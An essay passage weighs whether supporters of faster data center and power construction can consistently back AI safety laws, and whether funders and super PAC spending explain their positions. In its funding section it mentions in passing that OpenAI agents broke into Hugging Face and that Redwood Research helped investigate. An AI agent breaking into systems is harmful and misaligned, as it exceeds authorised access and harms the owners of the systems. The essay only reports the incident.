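The distinction would weaken if almost every town refused data centers, because companies would then have nowhere to build, like apartment builders when a whole region bans apartments. At present companies have plenty of options, and some federal obstacles were already easing before BAAJA. Willson (2026) reports in *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping* that a court ruling narrowing the Clean Water Act has let new data centers move through federal permitting much faster.

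### Why speed up the main input of something dangerous?

The other charge comes from people who also fear AI. Companies make models more capable partly by using more computing power, which requires data centers and the electricity to run them. If frontier AI might cause a catastrophe, helping companies get electricity faster helps bring that danger closer, and passing a safety rule as well may not make up for it.

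People who want AI to be safe but don't mind how fast it arrives can consistently support both easier data center construction and rules for AI models. Someone can want car factories to open quickly and still want cars to have brakes. SB 53 fits that view, since it doesn't limit how much developers train. The charge of inconsistency is more serious for people who want AI development to slow down, as Wiener now does. They have three replies.

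Rules about where data centers are built are a poor way to control what a model can do. A zoning board considers noise, traffic and water. It doesn't know whether the chips will process a hospital's records or train a model that can break into banks, and the same building may do both. If the board refuses a permit, the company can build in another county and train the same model there.

Existing data centers also have more than enough capacity to train a dangerous model. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state AI laws, would take about 70 million chip-hours on chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second and are kept 40 percent busy. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts to run and cool, the run would use about 100 million kilowatt-hours, less than a thousandth of the roughly 176 billion that American data centers used in 2023. Stopping new construction would limit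 how much larger the biggest runs could become and how many people could use the resulting models, but companies could still train models above the threshold.

This is a good argument against relying on local vetoes to make AI safe, but a weaker one for speeding up construction. Local vetoes are crude but can still slow AI development, so someone who wants less computing power used for AI needs a further reason to help companies get more of it.

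Another reply is that new power lines serve everyone, because they let wind and solar farms reach cities and can lower bills even for people who never use AI. But data centers may take much of the new supply. If total electricity use rose by 15 percent between 2023 and 2028, data centers would account for about 22 percent of the growth at the low end of the Energy Department's range and 63 percent at the high end. Faster AI development looks like a side effect of a law that mostly helps other people if the low figure is right, but if the high figure is right, someone who wants AI slowed would have to think the climate benefits were large enough to justify speeding it up considerably.

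The reply also applies only to infrastructure that others can share, so it doesn't justify special compute zones or a gas plant that serves a single data center.

The remaining reply is that government can oversee computing power more easily at home. American inspectors can visit a data center in Texas, and an American judge can order it to shut down. Neither has that power in the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and its partners announced a huge data center in 2025. Location matters a great deal for a cap on computing power, an emergency shutdown or protection against theft, though hardly at all for disclosure laws like SB 53.

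However, being able to inspect a data center is useful only if somebody does it. In a January 2025 order, President Biden offered federal land for large AI data centers on condition that companies evaluated the national security implications of the models they developed there. Trump revoked that order in July 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* describes the order that replaced it, which aimed to get data centers built quickly. The data center provisions of BAAJA that Edwards and Blum describe concern electricity and local governments and don't address the safety of companies' models.

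A project blocked in America also might not move abroad, because the United States can restrict exports of the chips a foreign site would need. Even if it did, moving would take time, and people who want a slowdown want that delay.

### Using local opposition to slow AI

People concerned about AI risk have debated for some time whether to join neighbors who oppose data centers, since permit requirements may slow construction. Supporters argue that data centers are large, hard to hide and unpopular, and that local opponents have already stopped or delayed some of them, while Congress has yet to act on frontier AI.

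Andy Masley, a writer from the effective altruism movement, worries about the risks of AI but thinks that most of the environmental case against data centers is wrong. In *The AI water issue is fake* (2025), he estimates that American data centers consumed about 0.2 percent of the country's fresh water in 2023, including the water used to generate their electricity. Most of those data centers served the ordinary internet rather than AI.

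Masley's figures count against treating water as a reason to oppose data centers everywhere. But a national average doesn't show whether a dry county has enough water for one large site, and it has no bearing on gas turbines in Memphis. His position is also coherent, because he can believe that AI could help someone make a biological weapon without believing that it uses too much water.

Someone who fears AI could still campaign against data centers over their water use because the argument is effective. This would be inconsistent for an abundance liberal. Klein objects to unions that threaten environmental lawsuits to get labor agreements, and a person who uses the water argument to slow AI without believing it is doing the same thing. The tactic can also easily fail, because a company that recycles its water, muffles its fans and pays for its own power may satisfy the neighbors and still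 train an equally dangerous model. And opponents of solar farms will be able to use any hearing requirements and grounds for lawsuits that activists strengthen against data centers.

A national moratorium avoids some of these problems, because a company can't escape it by moving to the next county. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in December 2025, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have since worked on legislation for a moratorium, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*. Its supporters can say openly that they want AI to slow down. But companies could still train new models on existing chips, and depending on how Congress defined a data center, a moratorium could also delay computing unrelated to frontier AI.

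### What someone who wants AI slowed can support

Someone who wants to slow AI development can consistently support power lines that many customers will share and prefer a direct limit on training to a fight over zoning. Congress could, for example, cap the computing power a company uses to train a model, as Wiener proposes. If the cap were enforced, a new data center could serve more users or run scientific software without making the largest training runs any larger, so building data centers would conflict much less with slowing AI.

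No such cap exists, so the order in which Congress acts matters. BAAJA is already law, but the bills that would let the government stop a dangerous model are not. Someone who supported BAAJA while thinking that AI is moving too fast has accepted somewhat faster AI development now in return for cleaner and cheaper electricity, and perhaps a limit on AI later. That trade can be reasonable, but only if they acknowledge they are making it. Fast permits specifically for AI's power supply are much harder to defend. A supporter of a slowdown should ask for something in return, such as the right to inspect the site and a duty to report large training runs, before the company gets its permit, because the government has much less to offer once the data center is running.

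## Whether money explains which rules abundance liberals oppose

It is unusual to want power lines built quickly and also want strict rules for the AI models that use the power, and critics on both sides look to funding for an explanation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, blames Open Philanthropy, the main funder of the effective altruism movement. According to Fortune (2025), he said that its "propaganda money" had paid for a global campaign to frighten people about AI. He cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries differ in so many other ways that the gap is weak evidence of one donor's influence.

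On the left, Jeff Hauser, who directs the Revolving Door Project, says that every rich person or group with an interest in deregulation has tied a "stale political agenda" to abundance. He is explaining why people want fewer rules elsewhere, whereas Sacks is explaining why they want rules for AI. Scott Wiener holds both positions, so a theory about money has to account for the combination.

### One funder for both causes

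Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, funds both abundance groups and AI safety groups. Most of the money it gives away comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

Coefficient Giving's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) appeared a week before Klein and Thompson's book. The organization promised to spend at least $120 million over three years to speed up scientific progress and lower the cost of living. It said it had already given almost $27 million to housing reform since 2015, several times the $5 million that Dean Ball had counted by late 2023. It had also given more than $20 million to groups that promote innovation, including the Institute for Progress. The new fund's list of possible targets included zoning, energy permits, clinical trial rules and occupational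 licensing, but not AI rules.

Dylan Gyauch-Lewis wrote in The New Republic that half of the fund, $60 million, came from Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The announcement doesn't support this. Good Ventures committed $60 million, other private funders matched it, and Collison contributed an unstated amount. Philanthropy News Digest's *Open Philanthropy launches $120 million fund to promote abundance* likewise credits the match to Collison "and other donors".

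Coefficient Giving spends far more on AI safety than on abundance. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to AI safety and security of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and forecasts more than $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure is nearly nine times the abundance fund's average of $40 million a year. A donor using abundance as cover for the AI industry would be unlikely to give so much more to people who warn about AI. However, Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, the AI company that has supported safety rules most openly, so a critic can still say that he may profit if those rules suit Anthropic.

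The two programs overlap a little. Coefficient Giving recently hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Open Philanthropy also gave $10,000 to Inclusive Abundance for a conference on scarcity in housing, energy and infrastructure, and filed the grant under its work on risks from advanced AI. The grant was tiny, but how it was filed suggests that people who worked on AI risk thought it was worthwhile to get to know abundance supporters.

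### Technology companies and their founders

According to Gyauch-Lewis, the two trade groups that helped sponsor the Abundance 2025 conference were Chamber of Progress and the New American Industrial Alliance. Chamber of Progress gets money from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and other technology companies. Some of these companies have fought AI safety rules, but Open Philanthropy, the leading funder of AI safety work, has also sponsored the abundance conferences.

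Sponsors don't necessarily choose the program. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI 2025), the Breakthrough Institute organized the conference and 13 policy organizations co-hosted it. Alex Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute told the audience that abundance was "bottom-up" and not an "astroturfed conspiracy". Trembath also points out that YIMBYs had been organizing for more than a decade. Gyauch-Lewis replies that a network of think tanks, donors and officials isn't what people usually mean by bottom-up. The reply is fair about the conference, but less so about the YIMBY activists who fought for individual projects before the movement had much funding.

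The best evidence for the left's theory comes from fundraising papers leaked in 2026, which Gyauch-Lewis describes in The American Prospect's *New Documents Detail Nine-Figure, Silicon Valley–Funded Abundance Movement* (2026). Zack Rosen, who founded California YIMBY and the Abundance Network, told potential donors that three billionaires had committed $260 million a year to abundance. When Gyauch-Lewis asked him about it, he said that actual grants were probably closer to $40 million. The lower figure is more believable because a fundraiser has a reason to make a movement look rich.

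According to the papers, four technology founders (Mark Zuckerberg, Moskovitz, Collison and Ken Duda) provide more than 80 percent of California YIMBY's funding. Rosen writes that he built the Abundance Network's San Francisco operation with Wiener's "policy and political team", and five of the six key employees he lists had worked in Wiener's circle.

Technology founders paid for much of the housing movement around Wiener. But Zuckerberg runs a company that builds frontier AI, while Moskovitz funds research into AI's dangers. We can't predict Wiener's views on AI from the fact that his housing allies relied on both men.

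### Bores and the Manhattan primary

The 2026 elections provide better evidence, because AI companies and investors spent openly on candidates. In August 2025, a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. According to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, the group was copying the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PACs spent more than $130 million in 2024 and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio.

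The group's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. In *Alex Bores*, an essay for The Nation, Bores (2026) writes that the group pledged at least $10 million against him and that its founders wanted to "make an example" of him. He told NOTUS that the money was like a venture capital investment, because the companies' returns "could be trillions".

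*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, while super PACs that favor AI safety rules spent $19 million for him. This primary accounted for more than half of the roughly $50 million that both sides had spent on the 2026 elections by late June.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote and had help from a $10 million contribution by former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Like Bores, Lasher favors restrictions on the AI industry. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. On election night he told the two AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues "from either of you".

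Voters replaced one supporter of AI safety rules with another, so the result wasn't a defeat for such rules. It also doesn't show how much the attacks hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But the $19 million spent in support of Bores could also explain much of that rise.

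Bores's race is evidence against the view that abundance is a front for AI companies. He had discussed abundance sympathetically, yet the best-funded industry group made him its main target. Lasher supported both AI safety rules and a halt to data center construction, which is closer to what left critics of abundance want, but the group spent its money on stopping Bores.

### Wiener, Chan and Anthropic's money

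Public First Action, the main group on the other side, supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). That was about a quarter of what the group had raised by the end of June, which was more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). A spokesman says that Anthropic's money may pay only for educating the public about AI policy, but the gift still leaves more of the other donors' money for elections.

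The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* reports that five other Anthropic employees gave more than $2 million on top of chief executive Dario Amodei's donation.

In October, Public First Action put $3 million behind Wiener in San Francisco. Zhou (2026) writes in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* that this could be more than his opponent, Connie Chan, had raised for her entire campaign. The Phoenix Project, which attacks Wiener from the left in *The Astroturf Network's Choice*, says he had already raised $5.7 million, more than twice as much as Chan, and that much of it came from local technology moguls.

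Chan, a city supervisor, also wanted to regulate AI, but the candidates disagreed about how to do it (Pho 2026, *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI*). The subject became more urgent in September, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, caused widespread alarm about AI companies "gambling with our lives", and canvassers had to prepare for harder questions.

Wiener and Chan's sharpest public disagreement was about whom voters could trust to regulate AI companies. Zhou (2026) reports in *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate* that Chan questioned Wiener's independence because an AI-funded group was spending millions to elect him. Wiener replied that he had actually regulated AI. After the election, according to Newsroom America, he said the group had supported him because he was the first American legislator to get an AI law passed. Chan conceded the day after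 the election (The Information, *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*).

Wiener's reply fits the dates. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, before Public First existed, and SB 53 became law a year before the $3 million arrived. The money can't have caused either bill, though he might have expected that some donor would eventually reward him. Chan's question was still reasonable, because voters were choosing someone who would make decisions about Anthropic, and gratitude can influence those decisions.

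### What Wiener and Bores count against

Wiener and Bores are good evidence against the simple version of the theory that abundance serves the AI industry. If that version were true, abundance politicians should oppose AI safety rules, or at least avoid the subject. Wiener and Bores both wrote such rules, and opponents then spent millions of dollars attacking Bores for it.

They are weaker evidence against a version that names a particular company, because the industry is divided. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found prominent supporters and opponents of SB 1047 within the industry, and Anthropic cautiously supported the amended bill. According to Sludge (2026), Anthropic's side also favors AI development, but wants some protections and wants states to be free to enforce stronger ones. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*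 (2026) that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". A critic could therefore accept that Wiener doesn't serve a16z and still suspect that he serves Anthropic.

The best way to test that suspicion is to find a case where Anthropic's interests conflict with Wiener's stated reasons. His proposals since the election come close, because a block on recursive self-improvement and a cap on computing power would restrict Anthropic along with everyone else. But a company already ahead might not mind a limit that makes it harder for rivals to catch up. A clearer test would be a bill that Anthropic openly opposed but that Wiener's own arguments supported.

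Wiener and Bores are also a very small sample, and they are famous partly because they combine views that people expect to conflict. Adam Kovacevich, who founded Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the super PACs were partly "sending a signal to other politicians". If the signal works, its effect will show in abundance supporters who decide to say nothing about AI, rather than in either of these two. Bores writes that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive races to avoid the subject.

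If a bill like the MONITOR Act reaches a vote in the next Congress, researchers could run a fairer test by comparing Democrats who champion abundance with similar Democrats who don't. They would need to separate politicians who received AI money before taking a position from those who received it afterward, and they couldn't treat a donation as proof of a politician's views. Think Big, a super PAC allied with Leading the Future, endorsed Representative Yvette Clarke of New York even though, as Sludge reports, she had proposed new rules for AI in housing, employment and credit.

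The charge that abundance organizations try to lift rules for industries they favor could still be true, because a think tank can ask Congress to exempt data centers from environmental review regardless of what Wiener and Bores do about AI models.

### Whether safety rules protect the largest companies

Another argument about money can hold even if everyone who supports a safety rule is sincere. In a 2023 essay on AI, Marc Andreessen borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists argued for bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the bans because they made more money when legal sellers were closed. Andreessen thinks AI safety advocates are the Baptists, and the bootleggers are executives of large AI companies who hope regulation will keep newcomers out.

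Some antimonopoly critics share this worry, because a license that only a giant company could afford would strengthen the companies they want to break up. Others worry about who writes the rules. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called it a conflict of interest for congressional fellows to work on AI policy when their fellowship depended on Open Philanthropy, which had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

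Supporters of the state laws can reply that the laws' main duties begin only at $500 million in annual revenue. A new company with ten employees doesn't have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor, so those duties can't keep it out of the market. This is a good answer for the smallest companies but a less complete one for those trying to catch up with the leaders. A fixed compliance cost of $10 million would be 2 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold, but only 0.02 percent for one with $50 billion. That gives the larger company an advantage, though 2 percent is unlikely to decide which of them survives.

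Approval before release could protect large companies much more. Suppose a new company spends $30 million a month and has only one model to sell. A 90-day wait would cost it $90 million before its first sale, while an established company could keep selling last year's model. Congress could best address this problem by exempting companies with little revenue, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A startup with no customers and $2 billion from investors could train a model as dangerous as any that OpenAI sells, and the safety rule would not cover it. Free testing and fixed deadlines would help newcomers without exempting them from the rule.

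The effect of a cap on computing power would depend on how Congress wrote it. A single limit for every company would constrain the largest first and give smaller ones a chance to catch up. A limit based on what each company already uses would preserve the current ranking, much as a city protects existing taxi drivers by licensing them and then issuing no more licenses. An abundance liberal who supports Wiener's cap should care a great deal about which kind of limit it sets.

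The campaign money is also evidence against the theory that large companies want safety rules to protect themselves. Brockman, the president of one of the largest AI companies, helped fund the campaign against Bores. If strict rules protected large companies well, he would have had reason to support Bores. He may have expected a light national law to suit a large company better than several stricter state laws, and Leading the Future does say that it wants a national framework. Anthropic could also benefit from safety rules for reasons that have little to do with its size. It had already promised to do much of what SB 53 requires, so complying may cost it less than it costs a rival starting from nothing.

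The rule may be worth having even if Anthropic benefits from it. Sunday closing laws were good or bad for reasons that had nothing to do with the bootleggers who profited from them. But a company's financial interest is a reason to read the details carefully, because one that supports a rule in principle may still try to shape its thresholds and exemptions.

### What funding can and can't show

Funding can explain why some causes become organized and others remain opinions. Many people in California thought rents were too high before any foundation took an interest. Grants paid for staff who could draft a bill, find a sponsor and keep working on it after it failed. Having a donor in common may also help explain why people in the housing and AI safety movements know one another, although Wiener says he became interested in AI safety through people at labs and startups in his district.

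Funding also matters when we have to take somebody's word for a fact. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. A skeptic can reasonably want evidence from people with other sources of income, and here it exists, because Hugging Face detected the attack itself. The same caution applies to The Argument, the magazine where Demsas defended abundance. Gyauch-Lewis says it has taken money from Collison and Open Philanthropy, but also that it has published several good articles critical of the AI industry.

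Funding can't show whether two beliefs conflict. Suppose a volunteer and a lobbyist on Moskovitz's payroll both support SB 79, which legalizes apartments near train stations, and SB 53, which makes AI companies publish their safety plans, and have the same reasons for doing so. Both are inconsistent if their reasons for supporting SB 79 count against SB 53, and neither is if they don't, regardless of who pays the lobbyist.
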